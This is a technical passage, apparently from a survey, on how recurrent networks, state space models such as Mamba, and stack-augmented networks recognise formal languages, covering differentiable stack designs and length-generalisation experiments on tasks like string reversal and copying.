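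A quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) resembles an LSTM, except that its gates depend only on the last few symbols, not on the hidden state. It can count, but it cannot change its updates based on the count. Merrill and colleagues illustrate this with the language of strings that begin with some number of a's and the same number of b's, followed by anything. An LSTM can detect and record when its counter returns to zero, but a single-layer QRNN cannot. To show this, they construct pairs of strings, one in the language and one outside it, that leave the QRNN in the same final state. A two-layer QRNN can recognize the language because its second layer can use the first layer's count.

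They then trained ordinary, unsaturated networks on strings of 64 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 2,048. The LSTM and the two-layer QRNN reached similar accuracy at every length, and the single-layer QRNN did worse. This fits the theory, although the test covers only counting tasks.

### A stack with a fixed number of slots

If brackets are never nested more than m deep, the list of open brackets has a maximum length, so a finite automaton is enough. In human language, m may be as low as three. But an automaton needs a separate state for every possible list, and standard methods of turning it into a network give each state its own hidden unit. For 100,000 kinds of bracket, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of three, Hewitt and colleagues calculate that this would take 10^20 units, while their own LSTM construction takes 150.

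It saves units by dividing the memory cell into m slots, each of which holds one open bracket. The oldest bracket is in slot 1, the next in slot 2, and so on. The gates operate the slots as a stack:

- For a push, the network offers the new bracket to every slot, but the input gate is open only at the first free one. The forget gate keeps everything else.
- For a pop, the forget gate erases the last occupied slot.
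- The output gate hides all the occupied slots except the last, so the hidden state shows only the top of the stack. The gates use this at the next step to find the right slot.

A simple RNN has no gates, so it shifts the contents of every slot down for a push and up for a pop. As in Korsky and Berwick's network, it computes both results and uses the input symbol to erase the wrong one, which doubles the number of units.

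A slot can identify one of k kinds of bracket with ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits, rather than one unit per kind. Hewitt and colleagues store each bit together with its opposite. Without the opposites, the pattern 11 would also activate a detector for 01, since the detector adds up the units that should be on. Including a few units added for technical reasons, the total is 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m for an LSTM and twice that for a simple RNN. For two kinds of bracket, an LSTM needs two units per level and a simple RNN needs four, so 256 units are enough for a depth of 128 in an LSTM and 64 in a simple RNN.

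That is far below the nominal limit of 8,192 levels for a simple RNN of this size, but the design is much more robust than storing digits in a fraction. Each unit only has to distinguish a few widely separated values, and the saturated gates and activations prevent small errors from growing. The nested strings can be of any length. Limiting the depth doesn't help in the same way with reversal, because every symbol of w is still unmatched when the separator arrives, so a limit on depth is also a limit on length.

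### State space models

Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, analysed models whose layers have the form

h_t = A(x_t) ∘ h_(t−1) + B(x_t)

where A and B depend on the layer's current input but not on its state. Mamba has this form, and so does the QRNN. The output of each layer passes through a nonlinear function before it reaches the next.

If the entries of A are never negative, as in Mamba, these models can recognise a regular language at finite precision exactly when it is star-free, meaning that recognising it does not require counting in cycles. The simplest language they cannot recognise is the set of binary strings with an even number of 1s, which a two-state automaton can recognise. On a long run of 1s, each entry of the state is repeatedly multiplied by the same nonnegative number and increased by the same amount, so the layer's output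 settles towards a fixed value while the correct answer alternates at every step. A gate of −1 would solve this by flipping the sign of the state at every 1. The models could also count the 1s, but later layers would then have to compute whether an arbitrarily large number is odd or even.

Strings of bounded depth are star-free, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that two layers can handle them with a number of units proportional to m log k, as in Hewitt and colleagues' constructions. The method differs because a layer whose gates cannot depend on its own state cannot find the first free slot. Instead, the first layer counts the current depth, and the second has a register for each depth that stores the last bracket opened there. When a closing bracket arrives at depth 3, the model compares it with register 3. The model never has to erase a register, because the next bracket opened at the same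 depth overwrites the old one.

Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) confirm in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* that precision also matters for state space models. These models recognise only regular languages with fixed-width arithmetic, but with unbounded precision they can also count and recognise some non-regular languages.

Sarrof and colleagues cite a further limit, proved by Merrill and others, on computation rather than memory. State space models can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve. If standard conjectures hold, some tasks that a finite automaton can do lie outside this class. However, exact copying is well inside it, so this limit does not explain why state space models have difficulty copying long sequences.

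### Whether training finds these solutions

All these constructions prove only that suitable weights exist. Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives, with 2 to 128 kinds of bracket and maximum depths of three and five. After 20 million training symbols, the networks' average error in predicting closing brackets was below one in 10,000, on strings up to twice as long as any in training. With 128 kinds of bracket and a depth of five, there are about 34 billion possible full stacks, so the networks cannot have memorised them all. But the test strings were nested no more deeply than the training strings, so the experiment does not show whether the networks would generalise to greater depth.

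Sarrof and colleagues had similar success with Mamba. They trained two-layer models on strings of up to 700 brackets, with eight kinds of bracket nested at most ten deep, and the models were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400. In a second experiment, they trained Mamba on 27 languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 100. It generalised perfectly on the star-free languages and did poorly on the other regular ones, as the theory predicts. It learned the counting languages at the training lengths but was less reliable on longer strings, where it had to count higher than in training. LSTMs were perfect on all 27 languages.

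Adding an undo instruction to a task can make a trained model less accurate on longer sequences. Hongxu Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, trained small Mamba-2-type models on sequences of instructions to write a bit, undo the last write, ignore a step or read the current bit. Each write pushes a bit onto a stack, and each undo pops one off. A two-layer model got 98.55% of sequences right at the training lengths of up to 50 symbols, but 87.35% at 51 to 100. Without the undo instruction, it got 99.05% at the longer lengths.

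Hongxu Zhou then tested the model on eleven writes followed by ten undos, a sequence within the training lengths. Accuracy fell to 41.10%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou attributes this to the model having learned to flip the current bit at each undo instead of recovering the earlier one, a shortcut that often worked in training because undos were rare and usually isolated. But flipping cannot fully explain a score below 50%, because ten flips lead back to the last bit written, which would match the correct answer, the first bit written, about half the time if the bits were random.

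Zhou concludes that the model stores the earlier bits but does not learn to retrieve them. The evidence comes from sequences that the model got right, so it may not apply to the failures, and all the results are from a single random seed. Mamba-2 is also more restricted than the models in Sarrof and colleagues' theorem, because all the state entries within one of its heads decay at the same rate. Nobody has proved that the theorem extends to Mamba-2, so weights that solve the task may not exist for it.

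## How a stack is made trainable

An external stack removes the limit on memory, but the network still has to learn from examples when to push and when to pop. Recurrent networks learn by gradient descent. The training program measures the error on some examples, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This method requires the error to change smoothly with the weights, which it does not do with an ordinary stack.

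Suppose the network computes a number z from its hidden state, pushes if z is positive and pops if z is negative. If a small change in one weight raises z from 0.3 to 0.301, the network still pushes, the stack holds the same items and the error stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't indicate whether a pop would have been better. When z crosses zero, the action flips and the error jumps, so the gradient is undefined there.

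One way round the problem is to tell the network the correct action at every step. Williams and Zipser trained a network this way to control a tape for balanced brackets, as Sun, Giles and colleagues describe in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (1993). Usually, though, the training data contain only the strings and the desired outputs. Sun and colleagues also considered storing the stack as the digits of a fraction, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, but rejected this because even a slight change in the fraction changes the symbols it encodes.

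The solution was to make pushing and popping a matter of degree. If the network can push an item with strength 0.6, a tiny change in a weight might raise this to 0.601, which slightly changes what the network reads from the stack and so slightly changes the error. This is called a differentiable stack. Gradient descent can train it together with the rest of the network, without examples of correct pushes and pops.

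### The loop between controller and stack

The recurrent network that operates the stack is called the controller. DuSell describes the connection between the two in a general form that fits most designs. At step t:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t, r_(t−1))
a_t = actions(h_t)
S_t = update(S_(t−1), a_t)
r_t = read(S_t)
y_t = W h_t + b

The first line is the usual recurrent update, with the previous stack reading r_(t−1) as an extra input. The controller uses the hidden state to compute the stack actions a_t, which include a vector v_t to push, and the scores y_t for the next output symbol. The stack carries out the actions, and its new top becomes the reading r_t, which the controller receives at the next step. The designs differ only in their actions and in how the stack updates and reads its contents.

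The stack has no trainable weights. Training adjusts only the controller and its connections to the stack, so the number of parameters does not depend on how large the stack grows. If the network pushes an item and reads it 50 steps later, the error signal can pass backwards through the stack from that reading to the original push, without passing through 50 updates of the hidden state.

The loop lags by one step, because the output y_t depends on the hidden state h_t, which the controller computes before it receives the new reading r_t. On the marked reversal 001#100, the automaton traced earlier does not change its stack at #. If a controller did the same, it could predict the first 1 correctly, since the 1 was already on top when it read #. But at the next step it would receive the same 1 again instead of the 0 underneath. The controller must therefore pop at #, one step earlier than the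 automaton.

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) argue that such workarounds probably make simple parsing tasks harder to learn. They connect the new reading r_t directly to the output y_t, which then depends on both h_t and r_t. This lets the controller leave the stack unchanged at # and pop once for each symbol it matches, as the automaton does.

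### The neural pushdown automaton

Giles, Sun and others proposed the first differentiable stack in 1990, as part of the neural network pushdown automaton (NNPDA). *Using Prior Knowledge in a NNPDA to Learn Context-Free Languages* (Das, Giles and Sun, 1992) describes a version in which a single action unit controls the stack. In the detailed account by Sun and colleagues, the unit's value A lies between −1 and 1. If A is positive, the network pushes the current input symbol with length A. If A is negative, it removes a total length of |A| from the top of the stack, and if A is close to zero, it does nothing.

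Graded actions alone don't make the stack differentiable, because the reading would still jump if the network read only the top item. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the stack holds, from the top, *a* with length 0.9, *b* with length 0.6, and then *c*. If the network pops 0.9, *a* disappears and *b* is on top. If it pops 0.899, *a* stays on top with length 0.001, and the reading switches from *b* to *a*. Their network therefore always reads a slice of total length 1 from the top of the stack. After the first pop, the slice contains 0.6 of *b* and 0.4 of *c*. After the second, it contains 0.001 of *a*, 0.6 of *b* and 0.399 of *c*, which is almost the same. The length of each symbol in the slice can be interpreted as the probability that it is on top.

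The network learned to accept or reject whole strings. After reading a valid string, it was supposed to have an output unit S at 1 and a stack of length L = 0, and after an invalid string, S at 0 or L at 1 or more. The difference S − L combines the two conditions, since it should be 1 for valid strings and at most 0 for invalid ones. Sun and colleagues found that both conditions seemed necessary in training, although either would be enough for an ordinary pushdown automaton.

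They approximated the gradient because the reading depends on the entire history of actions. Pushing slightly more of a symbol adds that amount at the top of the slice and forces the same amount out at the bottom. Their approximation includes only these two changes from the latest action and ignores the effects of earlier actions on the slice.

The early design could push only the current input symbol, whereas an ordinary pushdown automaton can have a separate stack alphabet. According to Das and colleagues, the early design learned palindromes over two symbols only from examples with added brackets, which in effect revealed the correct pushes and pops. *A Connectionist Symbol Manipulator That Discovers the Structure of Context-Free Languages* (Mozer and Das, 1992) used a stack differently. Its network learned to replace groups of symbols with single symbols, as a parser does when it combines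 words into phrases.

Two groups returned to the idea in 2015 with designs that are still in use. Both designs let the controller compute what to push, so the stack can hold any information from the hidden state, and neither needs Sun and colleagues' approximation to calculate gradients. DuSell named them stratification and superposition.

### The stratification stack

*Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) kept items with partial length. Each item in its stack is a vector with a thickness between 0 and 1. At every step the controller outputs a pop signal u_t and a push signal d_t, both between 0 and 1, and a vector v_t. The stack pops, then pushes, then reads.

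If s_t[i] is the thickness at step t of the item pushed at step i, the update is:

pop: s_t[i] = max(0, s_(t−1)[i] − max(0, u_t − the total thickness above item i before the pop)), for i < t
push: s_t[t] = d_t

The inner maximum is the part of the pop signal left over after it has removed everything above item i. The outer maximum prevents the thickness from becoming negative. The reading is a weighted sum of the vectors:

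r_t = Σ_i min(s_t[i], max(0, 1 − the total thickness above item i)) · v_i

The inner maximum is how much of the slice of thickness 1 is still unfilled when the reading reaches item i. The minimum takes the whole item if it fits, and otherwise as much of it as fits.

For example, suppose the stack holds items A, B and C, and the controller pops 0.5 and then pushes D with thickness 0.7:

| Item | Thickness before | After popping 0.5 | After pushing D | Weight in the reading |
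|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The pop removes all of C and the remaining 0.2 from B. The reading contains all of D, as much of B as fits, and none of A.

The same example shows how the minimum and maximum can produce zero gradients. If the pop signal rises from 0.5 to 0.51, B's thickness falls from 0.4 to 0.39, but the reading still takes 0.3 of B. Because the reading doesn't change, it provides no gradient for the pop signal, though a later reading may if B's thickness affects it. A slightly stronger or weaker pop doesn't affect C either, because C's thickness is already cut off at zero.

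Grefenstette and colleagues found that training could go wrong from the start if the controller initially popped more than it pushed. It then removes every item one step after adding it. Each pop empties the stack, so the pop signal's gradient is zero, and the stack never holds an item long enough for the network to learn that keeping it would help. In early experiments, whether the network learned a task depended heavily on its random initial weights. They solved this by initializing the pop signal's bias to −1. If the controller's other contributions are near zero, the pop signal then starts at about 0.27 and the push signal at 0.5, so part of each item stays on the stack. On short copying tasks, this worked for every set of initial weights they tried.

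Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) report in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* that networks with this kind of stack were nonetheless harder to train than LSTMs.

### The superposition stack

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, grade the choice of action instead of the thickness of items. The controller assigns a weight to each of the three actions:

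(push_t, noop_t, pop_t) = softmax(A h_t)

where A is a matrix of learned weights. The softmax function turns any three scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by applying the exponential function to each and dividing by the total. The new stack is the weighted average of the three stacks that would result from a full push, a no-op and a full pop. If V_t[1] is the top cell, V_t[2] the one below it, and so on, then:

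V_t[1] = push_t · v_t + noop_t · V_(t−1)[1] + pop_t · V_(t−1)[2]
V_t[i] = push_t · V_(t−1)[i−1] + noop_t · V_(t−1)[i] + pop_t · V_(t−1)[i+1], for i > 1

A push moves every item down one cell, a pop moves every item up one, and a no-op leaves them in place, so each cell's new value is an average of three old values. The network reads the top cell.

These equations follow DuSell's version, in which each cell holds a vector. Joulin and Mikolov used several stacks, ten in many of their experiments, and each cell held a single number. Each stack had its own action weights, so one could push while another popped. Their controller read the top two cells of each stack, and they sometimes left out the no-op.

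This design uses no minimum or maximum functions, and no action ever has a weight of exactly zero, so a pop that the controller hardly uses can still receive a gradient. The disadvantage is that items mix. Grefenstette and colleagues object that averaging across levels compresses the information in the stack, which undermines the purpose of unlimited memory. In their own design, the stored vectors never change.

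### Reversing three symbols

To reverse the string abc, a network needs three pushes and two pops. It reads c from the top after the third push, b after the first pop and a after the second. The table compares exact actions with actions of weight 0.9. For simplicity, the other 0.1 goes to the no-op. An entry such as 0.9b + 0.09a means the cell holds 0.9 times the vector for b plus 0.09 times the vector for a.

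| Action | Exact stack (top at left) | Top cell at weight 0.9 | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push a | a | 0.9a | 0 | 0 |
| push b | b a | 0.9b + 0.09a | 0.81a | 0 |
| push c | c b a | 0.9c + 0.09b + 0.009a | 0.81b + 0.162a | 0.729a |
| pop | b a | 0.738b + 0.147a + 0.09c | 0.672a + 0.081b | 0.073a |
| pop | a | 0.620a + 0.147b + 0.009c | 0.133a + 0.008b | 0.007a |

After the second push, for instance, the top cell holds 0.9 times the new symbol b plus 0.1 times the previous top, which was 0.9a. The second cell holds 0.9 times that previous top.

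The correct symbol has the largest weight at each of the three readings, so the network can still output cba. But its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.738 and then to 0.620, and the last reading includes a noticeable share of b. The weights in the top cell also no longer add up to 1. After the last pop they total about 0.78, and the rest corresponds to an empty stack.

These numbers can also be understood by imagining a machine that performs each action with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. Each cell of the superposition stack holds the average of that cell's contents over all possible runs of the machine. The run in which all five actions happen has probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The weight of a in the last reading is slightly higher, at 0.62, because some faulty runs also end with a on top. For example, a missed push and a later missed pop can cancel.

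### How blur compounds

The weight of the fully correct run is the product of the weights of its actions, so it shrinks exponentially as the number of actions grows. Reversing 40 symbols takes 40 pushes and about as many pops. If every correct action has a weight of 0.99, the fully correct run has 0.99^80, or about 45%, of the total weight. With 500 symbols and 1,000 actions, it has about 0.004%.

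The reading degrades less than these figures suggest because some errors cancel. If the missing 1% always goes to the no-op, the first of the 500 symbols still has a weight of about 13% when it should be on top. But the symbol next to it has about 12%, and much of the rest is spread over other nearby symbols, so on a random string the network could hardly tell which symbol was correct.

Blur also helps to explain why a network might succeed at the training lengths and fail on longer strings. If a network takes one action per symbol and gives each correct action a weight of 0.99, the fully correct run keeps 67% of the weight on a marked reversal of 40 symbols in total, but only 0.7% on one of 500. A network trained on the shorter strings gains little from sharper actions.

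The controller can represent much sharper actions. To give an action a weight of 0.99, its softmax score must exceed each of the other two by about 5.3. A lead of about 9.9 is enough for a weight of 0.9999, which keeps about 90% of the total weight on the correct sequence after 1,000 actions. The limit therefore depends mainly on how far training pushes the scores apart.

Another option is to round the actions after training. Joulin and Mikolov did this at test time, giving the chosen action a weight of 1 and the others 0. They say that it partly solves the problem on very long sequences, and on one of their counting tasks it turned partial success into complete success. Sun and colleagues rounded both the actions and the hidden states, which turned the trained network into an ordinary pushdown automaton. Rounding removes blur, but it can't correct a controller that gives the most weight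 to the wrong action.

In the stratification stack, small errors shift the reading instead of spreading it. Suppose every item has a thickness of 1, but each pop removes only 0.99. After 50 pops, half of an item that should be gone is still on top, so the reading is an equal mixture of that item and the correct one. After 100 pops, the reading is one item behind. If the items also had a thickness of 0.99, each pop would remove exactly one item and the error would not build up. So the stratification stack can work with partial actions over long sequences if the amounts pushed and popped match.

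### Time and memory

An LSTM does the same amount of work for every symbol, but a differentiable stack may have to update every cell at every step, and it can gain a cell with each symbol. For an input of n symbols, this takes up to 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 cell updates, or about half a million for 1,000 symbols and two million for 2,000. DuSell gives the running time of both designs as quadratic in the input length. Training memory is also quadratic, because calculating the gradient requires the earlier versions of the stack. A network that is only making predictions can discard them, so its memory use grows linearly.

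Grefenstette and colleagues describe pushing and popping as constant-time operations. This can hold if the program works down from the top of the stack and stops once it has used up the pop signal, because it would reach only one or two items when the items are thick. An implementation that follows their equations as written recalculates all the thicknesses at once, so it takes longer as the stack grows.

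The superposition stack is easier to run in parallel on graphics processors. Each of its cells depends on only three cells from the previous step, so a processor can update them all at once. In the stratification stack, an item's new thickness depends on the total thickness of everything above it.

Limiting the stack to a fixed size makes computation grow only linearly with the length of the input. DuSell reports that Yogatama and colleagues restricted a superposition stack to ten cells and discarded the bottom one whenever a push would exceed the limit. But the network's total memory is then fixed again, so at finite precision the counting argument applies to it as it does to a network without a stack.

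### One action per input symbol

Sun and colleagues showed how a neural network can follow the rules of a deterministic pushdown automaton exactly. They represent the state, the input symbol and the top of the stack as vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The controller multiplies every combination of one entry from each vector, and only one product is 1. The weight attached to that product determines the next state or action, so the weights work as a lookup table. This construction requires activations of exactly 0 or 1, but training needs activations that can also take values in between.

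DuSell cites a proof by Stogin and colleagues (2020) that any real-time deterministic pushdown automaton can be converted into a variant of the superposition stack network. A real-time automaton makes one move per input symbol. This restriction matters because some languages require a deterministic automaton to clear part of its stack before it reads the next symbol.

One such language consists of a string of letters, a string of digits and a marker, followed by one of the two strings in reverse. The marker # is followed by the reversed letters, as in ab011#ba, and $ by the reversed digits, as in ab011$110. Because the marker comes after both strings, the automaton has to store both, with the digits on top of the letters. In ab011#ba, it must remove three digits before it can check the letters, but only two input symbols remain after the marker. An automaton that can pop without reading input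 can clear the digits first, but a real-time automaton has no such moves. Its finite set of states can't make up for them, because the string of digits can be any length.

Allowing a fixed number of extra moves per symbol doesn't enlarge the class of languages, because there can always be more digits than those moves can clear. Yogatama and colleagues also tried a stack that can pop up to a fixed number of items per step. This may make some tasks easier to learn, but it would not overcome the limit, for the same reason.

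Joulin and Mikolov's network can handle the example because it has several stacks, so it can put the letters on one and the digits on another. Hao and colleagues address the limit more directly by placing the input in a differentiable queue. The controller decides how much to remove from the queue at each step, so it can pause the input while it works on the stack. A second queue collects the output, so the network doesn't have to produce exactly one symbol per step either. Hao and colleagues argue that this design, with an LSTM as the controller, can simulate any deterministic pushdown automaton that also produces output. Pausing the input does not help with unmarked reversal, however, which no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise.

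## Experiments on inputs longer than those in training

Since 2015, several groups have tested whether gradient descent can train a controller only on short inputs and have it use a stack well on long ones. They used ordinary recurrent networks for comparison.

### Two early tests

Joulin and Mikolov trained networks to predict the next symbol in a long stream of short patterns, with no markers between patterns. Each pattern had a size n, which grew during training but stayed below 20. The test went up to n = 60. The score was the share of sizes at which the network correctly predicted the symbols that were fully determined by earlier ones. A network that had only memorised the training sizes would therefore score about 33%.

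On five counting patterns, such as a run of a's followed by twice as many b's, the simple RNN never scored above 33%. The LSTM reached 100% on three and the stack network on four. Joulin and Mikolov thought the LSTM would have solved all five with a finer search for training settings, so these results are weak evidence in favor of a stack.

The reversal task used strings such as 2122=2212, where the equals sign separates a sequence from its reversal. The stack network kept predicting correctly on strings longer than those in training, while the LSTM and the simple RNN did not seem to generalise. The controller had no recurrent connections in these tests, so its ten stacks were its only source of information about earlier symbols. Joulin and Mikolov found that gradient descent alone was often too weak for the harder tasks, so they restarted training from new random weights and searched among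 the results. This makes it hard to tell how often a single training run would succeed.

Grefenstette and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols, drawn at random from 128 possible ones, and tested them on sequences of 65 to 128 symbols. They compared LSTMs of up to eight layers with single-layer LSTMs attached to a stack, a queue or a double-ended queue, which can add and remove items at both ends.

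| Network | Reversal, training lengths | Reversal, longer | Copying, training lengths | Copying, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best LSTM without added memory | 95% | 4% | 98% | 1% |
| LSTM with stack | 100% | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| LSTM with queue | 44% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM with double-ended queue | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the share of sequences that a network reproduced without error. Each memory generalised on the task that suits its order of access, and the double-ended queue, which can act as a stack or a queue, generalised on both tasks.

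The LSTM's failure has little to do with memory capacity. A symbol from an alphabet of 128 carries 7 bits, so the longest test sequence, at 128 symbols, carries 896 bits. Grefenstette and colleagues tried two LSTM sizes, and each layer of the smaller one had 256 hidden units and 256 memory cells, which nominally hold 16,384 bits. The eight-layer LSTM also had more than six times as many parameters as the stack network of the same width.

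The stack network's 89% on copying shows that tests at training lengths can be misleading. A single stack cannot perform exact copying, so the network must have relied at least partly on the LSTM's own state, which stopped working as soon as the sequences got longer.

Grefenstette and colleagues also built two tasks that resemble translation. One moves verbs to the end of a clause, and the other adds grammatical gender to articles. The plain LSTM also generalised on these tasks, getting 98% and 99% of the longer sequences right. On the gender task it beat the stack network, which got 93%. They attribute this to the grammars, in which short local dependencies far outnumber long ones. Longer inputs therefore test memory only if the task requires the network to store more as the input grows.

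The researchers selected the model of each type with the lowest average training loss. This mainly favoured the networks with added memory, because the plain LSTMs did about equally well from different starting weights.

### Fifteen tasks, with lengths up to 500

Delétang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, training more than 20,000 models on 15 tasks. They compared a simple RNN, an LSTM, a Stack-RNN (a simple RNN with one superposition stack), a Tape-RNN (a simple RNN with a tape) and a transformer, which has no hidden state and can access every input symbol directly. The recurrent networks all had 256 hidden units.

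Each network trained for a million steps, with 128 new strings of 1 to 40 symbols at each step, for a total of 128 million examples. The test inputs had 41 to 500 symbols. The score is the share of correct output symbols, averaged over all test lengths, and Delétang and colleagues count a task as solved at 90%. The score they report for a simple RNN, LSTM or Stack-RNN is the best of 30 runs, from ten random starting points at each of three learning rates.

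On the four tasks that a finite automaton can do, the simple RNN and the LSTM both reached 100%, so a stack could not improve the score. The table shows nine of the other eleven tasks, with means over the ten starting points in brackets. Guessing scores 50%, or 20% on the tasks marked with an asterisk.

| Task | Simple RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 100% (96.2%) | 100% (90.7%) |
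| Carry out pushes and pops on a given stack | 56.0% | 59.1% | 100% (93.8%) | 100% (66.9%) |
| Nested arithmetic modulo 5* | 41.3% | 59.2% | 96.1% (75.8%) | 95.4% (60.9%) |
| Solve a nested equation modulo 5* | 51.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% (46.1%) | 64.4% (37.7%) |
| Output a string twice | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% (51.6%) | 100% (90.0%) |
| Find the hidden symbol in a doubled string | 52.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% (53.6%) | 100% (66.1%) |
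| Output odd positions, then even ones | 51.0% | 55.6% | 51.9% (51.5%) | 100% (76.2%) |
| Add two binary numbers | 50.3% | 55.5% | 52.7% (50.9%) | 100% (74.3%) |
| Sort digits* | 27.9% | 99.3% | 78.1% (56.6%) | 70.7% (33.6%) |

The remaining two tasks, binary multiplication and square roots, defeated every network. None scored above 60%.

The transformer scored 62.3% on reversal, close to the two networks without added memory. Sorting was an exception to the general pattern, since the LSTM beat both networks with external memory. The LSTM can count, and sorting requires only one counter for each of the five digits.

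### What a score of 61% means

A score of 61% on reversal looks like a slight improvement on guessing, but it fits a more specific failure. Suppose a network gets the first 40 symbols of its output right and guesses the rest. On a string of length n, its expected accuracy is

(40 + (n − 40)/2) / n = 1/2 + 20/n

A network that recalls 40 symbols and guesses the rest with 50% accuracy would score 90% at length 50, 70% at length 100 and 54% at length 500. Its average over all lengths from 41 to 500 would be 60.9%, which was also the LSTM's best score. The simple RNN scored 62.0%, which corresponds to about 44 recalled symbols.

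This is an inference from averages, and other patterns of error could produce the same figure, such as a network getting 61% of the symbols right at every length. But accuracy in these experiments often fell sharply as strings got longer, which fits the calculation better than it fits a constant rate.

If the inference is right, both networks were reversing about as many symbols as the longest training string contained. The longest test string, at 500 bits, is far below the nominal limit for networks of this size, so the counting argument does not explain the failure. The networks seem to have learned to reverse only up to 40 symbols, which was the most that training required.

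The figure may be so close to 40 because of the order of the output. When a network reverses a string, the k-th symbol it outputs is one it read 2k − 1 steps earlier, whatever the string's length. Training on strings of up to 40 symbols covers only the delays for the first 40 outputs, so a network could learn those 40 delays separately without learning a general rule for reversal.

In copying, by contrast, the network has to hold every symbol in the first copy for as many steps as the string is long. Once the string has more than 40 symbols, no symbol has a delay that the network was trained on for this part of the task. The simple RNN did no better than guessing when it had to output a string twice, at 50.3%. The LSTM's 57.6% fits the explanation less well, since it corresponds to about 28 recalled symbols. Grefenstette and colleagues' LSTMs also did better at copying than at reversal by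 one measure. On inputs longer than those in training, the best got through about half of a copy before making a mistake, but only about 15% of a reversal.

The same failure can get very different scores depending on the measure. The hypothetical network that recalls 40 symbols scores 61% on Delétang and colleagues' measure, but it would score 22% if the measure were the share of the output before the first error, and 0.2% if only error-free strings counted. Part of the gap between the LSTM's 4% in the earlier test and its 60.9% in the later one therefore comes from the difference in measurement. A stack network that reverses perfectly scores 100% on all three measures.

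### How reliable the stack is

Over ten runs on reversal, the Stack-RNN's best score was 100% and its mean was 96.2%, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points. Since no run can score above 100%, these figures are essentially only possible if nine runs were practically perfect and one scored about 62%. The failed run did as well as a simple RNN with no stack, which suggests that its controller never learned to use the stack.

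Nested arithmetic was much less reliable. In an expression such as −(1 − 2) · (4 − 3 · (−2)), the network must store an intermediate result at each opening bracket and retrieve it when the bracket closes. The best run scored 96.1%, but the mean was 75.8%, well below the 90% that counts as solved.

Accuracy fell when Delétang and colleagues replaced the simple RNN with an LSTM, a more powerful controller, and kept the same stack. The best score on nested arithmetic dropped to 61.0%, about what an LSTM gets without a stack. On reversal, the best run was still perfect, but the mean fell to 94.0%. They suggest that an LSTM's ability to count is a disadvantage here. A stack machine needs a controller with a small, fixed set of states, and an LSTM's memory cells can reach values that never occurred in training.

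The equation task shows that a suitable memory is not always enough. The network has to find the value of an unknown that makes a nested expression equal to a given number. The unknown has only five possible values, so a machine with one stack can compute the result for all five at once if each item on the stack holds five intermediate results. The Stack-RNN reached 56.2%, less than the plain LSTM.

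### Training strings must be long enough

A stack also helps only if the training data encourage the network to use it. When Delétang and colleagues trained Stack-RNNs to reverse strings with a maximum length below 10, the networks failed on longer strings. They began to succeed when the maximum was somewhat higher, and the change was abrupt.

They think the likely reason is that a network can memorize very short strings. There are only 1,022 binary strings of one to nine symbols, so each would appear more than 100,000 times on average in 128 million training examples. There are about 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 symbols, so long ones rarely repeat in training and learning a general method helps the network much more.

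A stack makes a general solution available, but for the network to generalise, the training data must also make the alternatives worse. Even then, the controller may not rely on the stack, as the one failed run in ten suggests.

During training, the stack had 128 cells, each holding a vector of eight numbers. That was more than enough for 40 symbols but too few for 500, so Delétang and colleagues enlarged it by hand for the longer tests. The controller reads only the top cell, so it can use the same learned procedure with a stack of any size. But if the stack had stayed at 128 cells and discarded the oldest symbols, even a perfect controller that guessed the missing ones would have scored only about 78% on reversal.

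A score of 100% at these lengths also implies very sharp actions, since blur would otherwise have built up over about 1,000 pushes and pops. Delétang and colleagues saw accuracy decline slightly with length on some other tasks they count as solved, which they attribute to an accumulation of small numerical errors.

### Where a stack fails and a tape succeeds

On the task of outputting a string twice, the Stack-RNN's best score was 52.8% and the Tape-RNN's was 100%. Results followed the same pattern on the hidden symbol, odd and even positions, and binary addition tasks. All four tasks require the network to reach older symbols while keeping newer ones, which a single stack does not allow. The Stack-RNN's failure is therefore due to the limits of a single stack, as automata theory predicts, rather than to training.

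The comparison isn't quite even, however. Delétang and colleagues based their tape on a design by Suzgun and colleagues (2019), in which the network can write a symbol and then move left, move right or stay. They added two actions that jump left or right by exactly the length of the input. To copy a string, the network can write it down, jump back to the beginning in one step and read it out. With a general-purpose tape, the network would have to move back one symbol at a time and learn when to stop.

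The Tape-RNN also had the advantage of extra blank symbols, which gave it time to rearrange its memory before answering. The experimenters tried several amounts of this extra time, with both one tape and four, so its best score on each task is the best of 180 runs, compared with 30 for the Stack-RNN.

A tape is also harder to train than a stack. On the hidden-symbol task, the tape's mean accuracy was 66.1% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, which is consistent with three perfect runs and seven close to guessing. Even on reversal, where a stack is enough, the tape's mean was lower than the stack's. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the right sequence of tape actions is long and hard to find. Joulin and Mikolov had earlier found that a list in which the network could move left and right was less stable in training than a stack and overfitted more often.

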